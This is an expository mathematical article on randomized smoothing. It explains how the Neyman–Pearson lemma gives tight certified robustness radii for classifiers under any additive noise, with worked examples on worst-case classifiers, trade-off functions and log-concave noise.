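# Neyman–Pearson certificates for randomized smoothing with any additive noise

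## Smoothed classifiers and the certification problem

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique that makes any classifier more stable. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. The smoothed version adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins this vote by a wide enough margin, we can prove that no small change to the input, even one chosen to fool the classifier, would produce a different winner, and we can compute how small the change has to be. The strongest proof that uses only the vote shares relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The proof requires no knowledge of the classifier's internals and works for any noise that has a probability density.

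### Adversarial changes and their size

Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that leads a self-driving car to classify it as a yield sign. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of those without a proof. When an unproved defence survives a test, this shows only that one particular attack failed.

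Exact verification would solve the certification problem for a neural network, but it takes a lot of computation. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), no exact method had yet scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the output values of a network's internal units). Smoothing was then the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a large standard image collection.

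A proof needs a precise description of the attacker. The input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values, and the attacker adds a change δ, so the classifier receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. For δ = (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. The ball of radius r is the set of changes whose norm is at most r. In two dimensions, it is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

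These budgets allow very different attacks, so a radius is meaningful only with its norm. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a range of 255 steps in an ordinary image file, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can change one pixel by all 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. An ℓ1 budget of 1 allows the same single-pixel change, but only about 2.5 steps each if the attacker spreads it over 100 pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps allows a change of 8 steps on every pixel. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 pixel values, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of about 12.

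### The smoothed classifier

Call the original classifier f, the base classifier. It can be a neural network, a decision tree or a procedure that itself uses randomness, because the theory assumes nothing about it. Choose a noise density q, meaning a probability density on the d-dimensional input space, and let ε be a random draw from it. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which Pr[f(x + ε) = c] is largest.

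Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) give a geometric version of the same definition in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. The base classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each class, and g returns the class whose region has the highest probability under the noise distribution centred at x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each coordinate with standard deviation σ. The definition also allows other noise distributions, and Laplace and uniform noise are common alternatives.

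Wider noise makes the vote harder to disturb but destroys more of the image's content, and in the extreme g returns roughly the same class for everything. A network trained only on clean images may also do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same kind of noise added. The guarantee holds for any f, and training affects only how lopsided the vote is.

Suppose f returns class A, "hummingbird", for 80% of the noisy copies of a photograph. Certification uses two numbers: p_A, a lower bound on the probability that f returns A on x + ε, and p_B, an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up and hence of every other class. They are bounds because the exact probabilities for a large neural network can only be estimated by sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that implementations usually set p_B = 1 − p_A, which assigns all the remaining probability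 to a single rival class. Class A is then sure to win wherever its probability is above one half.

### What a certified radius guarantees

A certified radius at x is a number R for which there is a proof that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with norm below R. A certificate is sound if it never overstates the classifier's robustness.

The certificate guarantees that the output stays constant within the radius, but a constant output can be wrong. If a base classifier returns "hummingbird" for every input, its smoothed version has an infinite radius everywhere and misclassifies every photograph of a stop sign. Cohen and colleagues therefore judge a classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of a labelled test set that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

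The radius also applies only to g, so f may still change its output under a tiny perturbation. It holds for a single input, so each new input needs its own vote and radius. It covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. A slight rotation of a picture, which a person would hardly notice, can change many pixel values by a lot and so fall far outside the ball. The certificate guarantees nothing beyond R, where g may change its output just past the radius or stay constant for a long distance.

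### An attack on the input is a shift of the noise

When the attacker replaces x by x + δ, the smoothed classifier takes its vote over f(x + δ + ε). Shifting the input by δ has the same effect as leaving the input alone and shifting the noise distribution by δ. Before the attack, f receives a random point z from a distribution P with density q(z − x). After the attack, z comes from a distribution Q with density q(z − x − δ), while the decision regions of f do not change.

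This makes the attacker's effect independent of the neural network. The attacker can only shift P to Q, and both distributions are fully known because the defender chose q.

In a one-dimensional example, the input x is 0, the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the attacker moves the input by δ = 1. The noisy input has a density centred at 0 before the attack and at 1 after it, and the two densities overlap over most of their width. The base classifier assigns a class to each point on the line. Suppose that the points it assigns to class A have 80% of the probability under the first density.

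A's 80% vote share at x does not determine its share after the attack. If A covers everything to the right of −0.84, it holds 80% of the first bump and 97% of the second, so the attack increases its share. If A covers everything to the left of 0.84, it also holds 80% of the first bump but only 44% of the second, so it loses the vote. With a shift of 0.5 instead of 1, A would still hold 63% of the shifted bump in this second case and would win.

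### The worst case over every base classifier

Since the vote at x cannot separate a lucky colouring from an unlucky one, a proof has to cover them all. This gives the problem that the rest of the theory solves. The base classifier is unknown, except that it returns A with probability at least p_A under P. How small can the probability of A become under Q? Write

β_δ(p) = the smallest value of Pr[f(z) = A] for z drawn from Q, over all f with Pr[f(z) = A] ≥ p for z drawn from P.

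If β_δ(p_A) is above one half for every δ in a ball, then g returns A throughout the ball. The certified radius is the radius of the largest such ball. When p_B is smaller than 1 − p_A, we can use a finer test, which requires the smallest possible probability of A under Q to exceed the largest possible probability of the runner-up under Q. Both tests require two searches, one over all base classifiers for a fixed shift and another over all shifts in the ball.

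When δ = 0, the bumps coincide and β_δ(p) = p. If the shift is so large that the bumps do not overlap, which can happen with bounded noise such as uniform noise, then β_δ(p) = 0, because f might return A everywhere on the first bump and something else everywhere on the second. For shifts in between, β_δ(p) depends on how the bumps overlap, and therefore on the shape of q.

Yang and colleagues instead ask how large a share of the shifted noise a region can hold if it holds a share 1 − p_A of the original noise. They certify A if the answer stays below one half for every shift in the ball. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) treats the same problem for the average of any bounded function, of which a share of votes is a special case. Both solve the problem with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, using the ratio between the densities of Q and P at each point.

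The search over all f is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes nothing about f. The worst-case f may look nothing like a trained network, and a real network might withstand much larger shifts than the proof guarantees. Assuming nothing about f also lets the method apply to networks far too large to analyse directly.

### From loose bounds to a tight one

Any inequality that limits how much P and Q can differ yields a sound certificate. The simplest uses the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any one region. For the two bumps above, this distance is 0.383, so if class A starts with 0.8, it keeps at least 0.8 − 0.383 = 0.417. This bound is slightly pessimistic, because the left-hand colouring leaves A with 0.437 and no colouring with 80% of the first bump leaves it with less. The only region that loses the full 0.383 is the one to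 the left of the midpoint between the bumps, and it holds 69% of the first bump rather than 80%.

The first guarantee for smoothing came from differential privacy, a framework for publishing results computed from a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of the published output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. In the notation used here, differential privacy provides numbers η and γ such that, for every region S,

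P(S) ≤ e^η Q(S) + γ, and likewise with P and Q exchanged.

The inequality applied to the region of A gives a floor under its probability after the attack, (p_A − γ)/e^η. Applied to the runner-up, it gives a ceiling, e^η p_B + γ. The floor is above the ceiling, and A still wins, whenever

p_A > e^(2η) p_B + (1 + e^η) γ.

For Gaussian noise, a standard formula relates γ to η, σ and the length of δ, and choosing the best η gives an ℓ2 radius. This radius is loose, partly because a single pair (η, γ) only coarsely summarizes how the two Gaussians differ. Still, the argument was enough for the first certified defence of a network at ImageNet scale.

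Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality by the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions with an adjustable order α > 1. Between two Gaussians a distance ‖δ‖ apart it equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running f on the noisy input cannot increase the divergence, so the label distributions before and after the attack differ by at most this amount. Li and colleagues then proved that the winning label can change only if the divergence between the label distributions reaches at least

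−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½ p_A^(1−α) + ½ p_B^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The smoothed classifier's prediction does not change if α‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below that value for some α. The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that meets this condition.

Cohen and colleagues obtained the first tight ℓ2 radius for Gaussian noise by finding the base classifier that does worst against a given shift of the noise, using an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A radius is tight if, for any longer δ, some base classifier f consistent with p_A and p_B has a smoothed version that no longer returns A. The radii below, in multiples of σ, follow from the four arguments for Gaussian noise with p_B = 1 − p_A.

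| Argument | p_A = 0.8 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Differential privacy | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.67 | 1.91 |
| Tight bound | 0.84 | 2.33 |

The crude total variation bound does surprisingly well at p_A = 0.8, but it can never certify a radius above 1.35σ, even when every vote goes to class A. The Rényi bound and the tight bound grow without limit as p_A approaches 1. Li and colleagues also derived an ℓ1 radius for Laplace noise, and they report that a separate analysis proved it tight when there are only two classes.

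*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* extends the divergence approach to arbitrary noise by replacing the shifted distributions with a larger set, which contains every distribution within certain limits of P on one or more f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function of the ratio between two densities. Because the larger set includes distributions that no shift could produce, the radii are usually looser outside the Gaussian case. However, Rose and Oprea (2026) note in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that one special family of these divergences recovers the tight certificate.

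## The Neyman–Pearson lemma and the worst-case classifier

Total variation, differential privacy and the Rényi divergence each give a lower bound on class A's share of the vote after a shift, but the bound is usually lower than necessary. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the exact minimum and a base classifier that attains it. Neyman and Pearson proved the lemma for the statistical problem of deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

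### A test between two distributions

A statistician receives one sample z and knows that it came from either distribution P or distribution Q. A test is a rule that uses z to answer "P" or "Q". Answering "Q" to a sample from P is a type I error, and answering "P" to a sample from Q is a type II error. The statistician sets a limit α on the type I error rate and looks for the test with the lowest type II error rate within that limit.

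The best test outputs "Q" where the likelihood ratio Q(z)/P(z) is above a threshold and "P" where it is below, where P(z) and Q(z) are the two densities at z. The threshold is set so that the type I error rate equals α. For the two Gaussians from the earlier example, with σ = 1 and P centred at 0 and Q at 1, the ratio is e^(z − 1/2). This grows with z, so the best test outputs "Q" to the right of some cut. With α = 0.2, the cut is at 0.84, and the test wrongly outputs "P" for 44% of the samples from Q.

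The unlucky colouring in that example had the same cut and left class A with the same 44%. The numbers agree because a base classifier is a test that answers "P" when it outputs class A and "Q" when it outputs any other class. Class A's share of the vote is 1 − α before the attack and the type II error rate after it. A classifier that gives A 80% of the vote at x and as little as possible after the shift is therefore the best test at α = 0.2. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) defines a smoothed classifier this way, as a collection of tests, one for each class, with the neural network serving as the test.

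### The certification form and its proof

Let h(z) be the probability that f returns A at z. If f is deterministic, h(z) is 0 or 1, and if f uses randomness, h(z) can be any value from 0 to 1. Class A's share of the vote is ∫hP before the attack and ∫hQ after it, where the integrals run over the whole input space. The certification problem is to find the h that minimizes ∫hQ while keeping ∫hP ≥ p.

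The solution is a threshold rule h*. For some κ ≥ 0,

h*(z) = 1 where Q(z) < κP(z), and h*(z) = 0 where Q(z) > κP(z).

Where Q(z) = κP(z), h* may take any values between 0 and 1. For any p below 1, we can choose κ and these values so that ∫h*P = p. By the lemma, every h with ∫hP ≥ p then satisfies ∫hQ ≥ ∫h*Q.

The proof starts from an inequality that holds at every point z:

(h(z) − h*(z)) · (Q(z) − κP(z)) ≥ 0.

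Where Q(z) < κP(z), h* is 1, so neither factor is positive and their product is at least 0. Where Q(z) > κP(z), h* is 0, so neither factor is negative. Where the two sides are equal, the second factor is 0. Integrating over all z and rearranging gives

∫hQ − ∫h*Q ≥ κ(∫hP − ∫h*P) = κ(∫hP − p) ≥ 0.

The last step uses the constraint ∫hP ≥ p and the fact that κ is not negative. This completes the proof.

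The argument holds for any input dimension, whatever the smoothness of f or the shape of its decision regions, and Q need not be a shifted copy of P. The inequality contains a product rather than a ratio, so it also holds at points where P(z) = 0. The minimum ∫h*Q depends on P, Q and p but not on any other property of f, so any two networks with an 80% vote for A get the same certificate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls this property function independence.

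The proof extends easily. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the lemma to functions with values between any two numbers a and b. Such a function becomes an h when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the lemma also bounds the average confidence score that a network gives to a class. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) replaces κP by a weighted sum of several densities and can then use vote shares measured under more than one noise distribution.

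### Filling the knapsack

The threshold rule also solves a packing problem, in which an adversary designs f to give class A a total probability of p under P and as little probability as possible under Q. The adversary assigns points to A in increasing order of the ratio Q(z)/P(z), because points with low ratios add the least probability under Q for each unit of probability under P, and stops when A's probability under P reaches p. The ratio at the stopping point is κ. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) similarly describes the least robust model as one that returns A where noise around the clean input is likely to land and noise around the attacked input is not.

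Computer scientists call this a fractional knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses items by value per unit of weight and may cut the last item to make it fit. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for solving it when the noise has a likelihood ratio that takes finitely many values. The algorithm groups the points into regions of equal ratio, sorts the regions, and assigns them to A until the quota is full. After sorting, its running time is proportional to the number of regions.

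Suppose the noisy input can land in only four cells, with these probabilities before and after the shift:

| Cell | P | Q | Q/P | Part assigned to A at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | all |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | all |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | half |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | none |

Cells 1 and 2 have a total probability of 0.7 under P, so at a vote share of p = 0.8 the worst-case classifier also assigns half of cell 3 to A, which adds the remaining 0.1. The probability of A under Q is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45. This is below one half, so a vote share of 0.8 is not enough to certify A against this shift. At p = 0.9, all of cell 3 is assigned to A, and its probability under Q is 0.6, which is enough. Between these two cases, each extra 0.01 of vote share raises the worst-case probability by 0.015. It reaches one half when 0.3 + 1.5(p − 0.7) = 0.5, or p ≈ 0.833.

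### Ties at the threshold

At p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier in this example returns A for half of the samples that land in cell 3. A deterministic classifier can't do this, because it gives each cell a single label. Among deterministic classifiers that return A with probability at least 0.8 under P, the worst returns A on cells 1, 2 and 3, which have total probability 0.6 under Q. A vote share of 0.8 is therefore enough to certify A only if f is known to be deterministic.

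*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this difference for noise on text, where each possible noisy input is a separate string, just as each cell here is separate. When the classifier always outputs 0 or 1, the paper replaces the fractional knapsack with a 0–1 knapsack, in which items cannot be cut. It solves this by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller subproblems, and the resulting bound is at least as high as the fractional one.

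The gap disappears when the noise has a density. For uniform noise on the interval from −1 to 1, with x = 0 and a shift of 0.5, the ratio Q/P is 0 to the left of −0.5, 1 between −0.5 and 1, and infinite to the right of 1. The interval from −0.5 to 1 is therefore a tie, with 75% of the probability under P. With p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier first returns A to the left of −0.5, which has 25% of the probability under P and none under Q. It must also return A on part of the tie that has 55% of the probability under P. Returning A from −1 to 0.6 meets both requirements without any randomness, and gives A a probability of 55% under Q.

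The same construction works in any dimension. On the tie, Q(z) = κP(z), so parts with equal probability under P also have equal probability under Q, and it does not matter which part we choose. As we move a hyperplane across the tie, the probability behind it grows continuously from zero, because a density gives no probability to the hyperplane itself. At some position this probability equals the missing amount, and a deterministic classifier can return A on the part behind the hyperplane and another class on the rest of the tie. This step is unnecessary for Gaussian noise, because each value of the ratio occurs with probability zero. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) assumes this property when it states the lemma, so it can omit the rule for ties.

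Adding a continuous part to discrete noise also removes the ties. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, study an attacker who changes a text and an accompanying image together. Their smoothing method replaces random words or word pieces in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image. The Gaussian noise spreads the ratio over a continuous range, so a single threshold κ meets the quota exactly.

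Their analysis also shows that certifying the text and the image separately is not enough. The likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of the ratios for the text and the image. A threshold on this product defines the worst-case region, which separate thresholds on the two ratios generally cannot describe. An attacker can therefore stay within the certified limit for each part and still change the decision on the pair.

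### The worst-case probability as a curve

The minimum ∫h*Q is the worst-case probability β_δ(p). For a fixed shift, we can plot it as a curve against p. In the four-cell example, the curve consists of straight segments joining (0, 0), (0.4, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3), (0.9, 0.6) and (1, 1).

The slope of the curve at p is the threshold κ, because a small increase in vote share comes from points whose ratio is κ. The adversary uses up the points in order of increasing ratio, so the slope never falls as p grows, and the curve is convex. An increase in A's share therefore raises the floor most when the share is already close to 1. In the example, raising the share from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the floor by 0.15, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 lifts it by 0.4.

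Convexity can also be proved without the lemma. If one classifier attains the floor at p₁ and another attains it at p₂, then choosing between them by a fair coin toss for each input gives a mixed classifier. Its vote share is halfway between p₁ and p₂ under P, and halfway between the two floors under Q. The floor at the midpoint therefore cannot be higher than the average of the two floors. The same argument works with a biased coin.

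The curve never decreases, because raising p leaves the adversary with fewer classifiers to choose from. A certificate can therefore use a lower bound p_A in place of the true vote share, since a true share above p_A cannot lower the worst-case share after the shift. The curve also satisfies β_δ(p) ≤ p, because a classifier that ignores its input and returns A with probability p has the same share before and after any shift. Lee and colleagues note that the curve is strictly increasing unless some region has positive probability under P and none under Q. In the uniform example, such a region has probability 0.25 under P, so β_δ(p) is 0 up to p = 0.25 and p − 0.25 from there on.

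Statisticians know this curve in mirror image. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define the trade-off function T(P, Q) of two distributions. Its value at α is the lowest type II error rate of any test with a type I error rate of at most α. Since a vote share of p corresponds to α = 1 − p,

β_δ(p) = T(P, Q)(1 − p).

They also prove that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a trade-off function for some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex, continuous, non-increasing and at most 1 − α. In terms of β_δ, these are the properties derived above, plus continuity.

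Dong and colleagues introduced the function to improve differential privacy. In their version, called f-differential privacy, the guarantee is a whole curve. The f in the name is that curve, not a classifier, and a data release satisfies the guarantee if the trade-off function for any two neighbouring databases lies on or above it. The older guarantee with two numbers η and γ is a special case. Written in terms of the vote share p, its curve is the largest of

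0, e^(−η)(p − γ) and 1 − γ − e^η(1 − p).

The expression e^(−η)(p − γ) is Lecuyer and colleagues' lower bound on the top class's probability. A single pair (η, γ) replaces the curve β_δ with straight lines that lie on or below it. In the four-cell example at p = 0.8, the pair e^η = 4, γ = 0 is valid but gives a lower bound of only 0.2. The pair e^η = 1.5, γ = 0.25 gives the exact value, 1 − 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, because its line has slope κ and touches the curve at that point. Dong and colleagues show that taking the smallest valid γ for every η ≥ 0 recovers the whole curve if it is symmetric, meaning that exchanging P and Q leaves it unchanged. The curve is symmetric whenever the noise density has the same value at ε and −ε.

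*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) applies the curve to smoothing. It derives the Gaussian radius of Cohen and colleagues from f-differential privacy, then uses the privacy literature's rules for combining several noisy steps. Suppose a defence takes k noisy measurements of an input, with Gaussian noise of standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_k, and each measurement may depend on the results of the earlier ones. The certified ℓ2 radius is the same as for a single measurement whose σ satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k², so adapting to the input does not reduce the certified radius. The paper's defence uses the first measurement to find the relevant parts of an image and the second to classify it.

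### Two conditions for certifying a class

If we know only p_A, the test for a shift δ is, as before,

β_δ(p_A) > 1/2.

The threshold of 1/2 comes from majority voting, and other decision rules need other thresholds. Delattre and colleagues certify a safety filter that labels an input "unsafe" whenever the smoothed probability of that label exceeds 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so they compare the worst-case probability with that number.

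The finer test, which also uses p_B, follows from the same lemma applied to the complement of a rival's region. Let B be any class other than A. Under P, f returns B with probability at most p_B, so it returns something other than B with probability at least 1 − p_B. The lemma makes no distinction between "f returns A" and "f returns something other than B", since both are events with a known minimum probability under P. After the shift, f therefore returns something other than B with probability at least β_δ(1 − p_B), and it returns B with probability at most 1 − β_δ(1 − p_B). Class A beats every such B if its floor is above this ceiling, which gives

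β_δ(p_A) + β_δ(1 − p_B) > 1.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) derives the upper bound on a rival class's probability directly, by assigning the rival the points with the highest likelihood ratio first. In the four-cell example with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the rival takes cell 4 and has probability 0.4 after the shift. Class A keeps at least β_δ(0.8) = 0.45, so it wins even though this bound is below one half. The remaining 0.15 belongs to other classes. The sum β_δ(0.8) + β_δ(0.9) = 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 exceeds 1, as the formula requires.

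If we set p_B = 1 − p_A, the runner-up condition becomes 2β_δ(p_A) > 1, which is the condition for p_A alone. A smaller p_B never makes the condition harder to satisfy, because β_δ never decreases. Lyu and colleagues write the same condition with trade-off functions, as T(1 − p_A) ≥ 1 − T(p_B), where T is a curve that lies on or below the trade-off function of every shift in the ball. They allow equality, but we use a strict inequality because at equality A and a rival could tie after the shift, and the definition of g does not specify a winner in a tie.

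### What "tight" means

A base classifier is consistent with p_A and p_B if, under P, it returns A with probability at least p_A and each other class with probability at most p_B. Let R be the largest radius for which the runner-up condition holds throughout the ball. This radius is tight if every larger ball contains a shift under which A has no strict lead for some consistent base classifier.

The lemma shows how to build such a classifier. Let δ be a shift just beyond R for which β_δ(p_A) + β_δ(1 − p_B) ≤ 1. The classifier assigns the points of lowest ratio to A until A has probability p_A under P, and the points of highest ratio to a rival B until B has probability p_B. The two regions need not overlap, because p_A + p_B ≤ 1. Points in between go to other classes. Under Q, A has its minimum possible probability and B its maximum, so by the inequality B ties or beats A.

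The construction assigns the points in between to other classes, and it needs enough of them to keep each one's probability at or below p_B. With K classes in total, this means p_A + (K − 1)p_B ≥ 1. Exact probabilities always satisfy this inequality. Loose estimates of p_A and p_B might not, and the true worst case is then milder than the one the formula gives.

Whether the radius is tight depends on what we know about f. If we know only p_A, a single rival could hold all the remaining votes, so we cannot prove a radius larger than the one from β_δ(p_A) > 1/2. If we also know that p_B is smaller than 1 − p_A, that radius may no longer be tight, as the four-cell example showed. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the one-half condition as tight for two classes and only sufficient for more. They also note that the finer condition is hard to use for a deep network because it needs reliable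 estimates for every class.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise, a failing classifier exists for every δ longer than R. This classifier is different for each direction of δ. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier that gives A 44% of the vote after a shift of +1 gives it 97% after a shift of −1.

A classifier may therefore keep its answer beyond a tight radius. In the four-cell example, a classifier that returns A on cells 1, 2 and 4 has a vote share of 0.8 before the shift and 0.7 after it. The floor is 0.45, which is below one half, so the certificate does not cover this shift even though A still wins comfortably. For a two-class linear classifier with Gaussian noise, however, Cohen and colleagues show that the certified radius is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary, so a shift toward the boundary just past the radius does change the answer.

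## How the noise density shapes the worst case

The worst-case classifier depends on the noise only through the likelihood ratio Q(z)/P(z). For some noise densities, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of the attack, and the worst case has a one-line formula. For others, the ratio rises and then falls, and a certificate that doesn't account for the fall gives too large a radius.

### The log-likelihood ratio as a random number

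Take the logarithm of the ratio at a noisy input z:

L(z) = log(Q(z)/P(z)).

L is positive where z is more likely after the attack and negative where z is more likely before it. Because z is random, L is a random number, and its distribution depends on whether z comes from P or from Q. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) calls L the privacy loss random variable. Papers on privacy often define it with the opposite sign.

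The threshold rule assigns a point to class A when L is below log κ. Apart from ties, A's vote share is therefore the probability that L < log κ, taken under P before the attack and under Q after it. Certifying a photograph with 150,528 pixel values thus reduces to comparing the one-dimensional distributions of L under P and Q.

For Gaussian noise we can write both of them down. The squared terms in the two densities cancel, which leaves

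L(z) = δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²),

where δ·(z − x) is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm. Let m = ‖δ‖/σ. Then L is Gaussian with variance m², and its mean is −m²/2 under P and +m²/2 under Q. The number of pixels has dropped out, so an attack on one pixel and an attack on all of them have the same worst case if their ℓ2 lengths agree.

If the noise has independent coordinates, L is a sum of one term per coordinate, and coordinates the attacker doesn't change contribute zero. If the attacker changes many coordinates slightly, L is a sum of many small independent terms, so we expect it to be nearly Gaussian. Awan and Dong (2022), in *Log-Concave and Multivariate Canonical Noise Distributions for Differential Privacy*, cite a central limit theorem of this kind for trade-off functions that holds under general assumptions. The theorem can't apply to uniform noise,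 because L can then be −∞.

### Reweighting by e^L

The two distributions of L are not independent pieces of information. Since Q(z) = e^(L(z)) P(z) wherever P(z) > 0, every set S of finite values satisfies

Pr_Q[L ∈ S] = ∫ Q(z) dz = ∫ e^(L(z)) P(z) dz,

where both integrals run over the points z with L(z) in S. The distribution of L under Q is therefore its distribution under P with each value ℓ reweighted by e^ℓ. In the four-cell example, multiplying each cell's probability under P by its ratio gives its probability under Q.

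If L has no ties at the threshold, we choose κ so that Pr_P[L < log κ] = p, and then

β_δ(p) = E_P[e^L · 1{L < log κ}],

where E_P is the average under P and the last factor is 1 when L < log κ and 0 otherwise. Only the distribution under P appears. Points with P(z) = 0 and Q(z) > 0 have L = +∞, and the reweighting misses them. The average of e^L under P is then below 1, and the shortfall is the probability of these points under Q. They don't affect β_δ, because the worst-case classifier never assigns them to A. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) uses this fact as a definition: with our sign, a random number can serve as L under P if the average of e^L is at most 1 and L is never +∞.

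We can also bound β_δ without finding the right threshold. For any κ ≥ 0 and any h with ∫hP ≥ p,

∫hQ = κ∫hP − ∫h(κP − Q) ≥ κp − E_P[max(κ − e^L, 0)].

The inequality holds because h lies between 0 and 1, so the second integral is largest when h is 1 exactly where κP exceeds Q. Every κ gives a sound lower bound, and setting κ to the worst-case classifier's threshold gives the exact value. At p = 0.8 in the four-cell example, κ = 1.5 gives 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45, the exact floor, while κ = 1 gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With κ = 1, the bound is p minus the total variation distance, so the total variation certificate is a special case. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) derives the corresponding conversion for privacy guarantees and describes the distribution of L as capturing essentially everything about how well an observer can distinguish P from Q.

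### Log-concave noise in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0, and is shifted right by t > 0. Write g = log q, so that L(z) = g(z − t) − g(z). The density q is log-concave if g is concave, meaning that the graph of g never lies below a line segment joining two of its points. The graph of g is a downward parabola for a Gaussian density and a tent for a Laplace density. For a uniform density, g is constant on an interval and −∞ elsewhere. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) reviews many other examples, including the logistic density and the family proportional to exp(−|z|^r/r) for r ≥ 1.

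The ratio of the shifted density to the original never decreases in z, for every t > 0, exactly when q is log-concave. To prove this, suppose first that g is concave and take two points z < z′. The points z and z′ − t both lie between z − t and z′, and the two pairs have the same sum. For a concave function, the inner pair has the larger total, so

g(z) + g(z′ − t) ≥ g(z − t) + g(z′).

Moving terms across gives g(z′ − t) − g(z′) ≥ g(z − t) − g(z), which is L(z′) ≥ L(z).

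Conversely, suppose that L is nondecreasing for every t. Setting z′ = z + t in the same inequality gives 2g(z) ≥ g(z − t) + g(z + t), so the value of g at a midpoint is at least the average of its values at the two ends. This property is slightly weaker than concavity in general, but Saumard and Wellner note in a related proof that the two are equivalent under a mild continuity condition.

Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses it for models in which a person observes an unknown quantity plus noise. Under log-concave noise, a higher reading is evidence for a higher quantity, whatever the person believed beforehand.

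For certification, monotonicity means that the points with the lowest ratio are those furthest to the left. The worst-case classifier returns A on a half-line that ends at some cut c. Let F be the noise's cumulative distribution function, so that F(c) is the probability that the noise is at most c. The half-line has probability F(c) under P, so c = F⁻¹(p). Under Q the noise has moved right by t, and the half-line has probability F(c − t). Hence

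β_t(p) = F(F⁻¹(p) − t).

If the noise is also symmetric about zero, a shift to the left gives the same floor as an equal shift to the right, and the floor stays above one half for every t below F⁻¹(p). In one dimension, F⁻¹(p) gives the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform radii. With independent log-concave coordinates in any dimension, the formula also holds when the attacker changes a single coordinate, because the factors for the other coordinates cancel in the likelihood ratio.

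Dong and colleagues prove that the formula holds for all t > 0 only if the noise is log-concave. Their proof uses the slope of F(F⁻¹(p) − t) with respect to p, which is q(c − t)/q(c), the likelihood ratio at the cut c = F⁻¹(p). A worst-case curve is always convex, so its slope never falls as p grows. If the formula gives the true curve, the ratio never falls as c moves right, so the density is log-concave by the equivalence above.

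The formula has to be checked "for all t" because it can hold at one shift length and fail at a shorter one in the ball. Awan and Dong study the Tulap distribution, whose density is constant on steps of length 1 and drops by a fixed factor from each step to the next one further out. If the shift is exactly 1, the ratio takes one low value to the left of 1/2 and one high value to the right, and the formula is correct. If the shift is 1/2, the ratio is high between 1/2 and 1 but returns to 1 between 1 and 3/2, so a half-line is no longer always the worst region.

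Log-concave noise also lets us split a shift into steps without loosening the bound. Applying the formula for a shift t and then for s gives F(F⁻¹(p) − t − s), the exact floor for t + s. For other noise, Dong and colleagues' result on groups of database records still gives a sound bound, β_(s+t)(p) ≥ β_s(β_t(p)). This bound can be loose because the classifier that does worst on the first step may differ from the one that does worst on the second.

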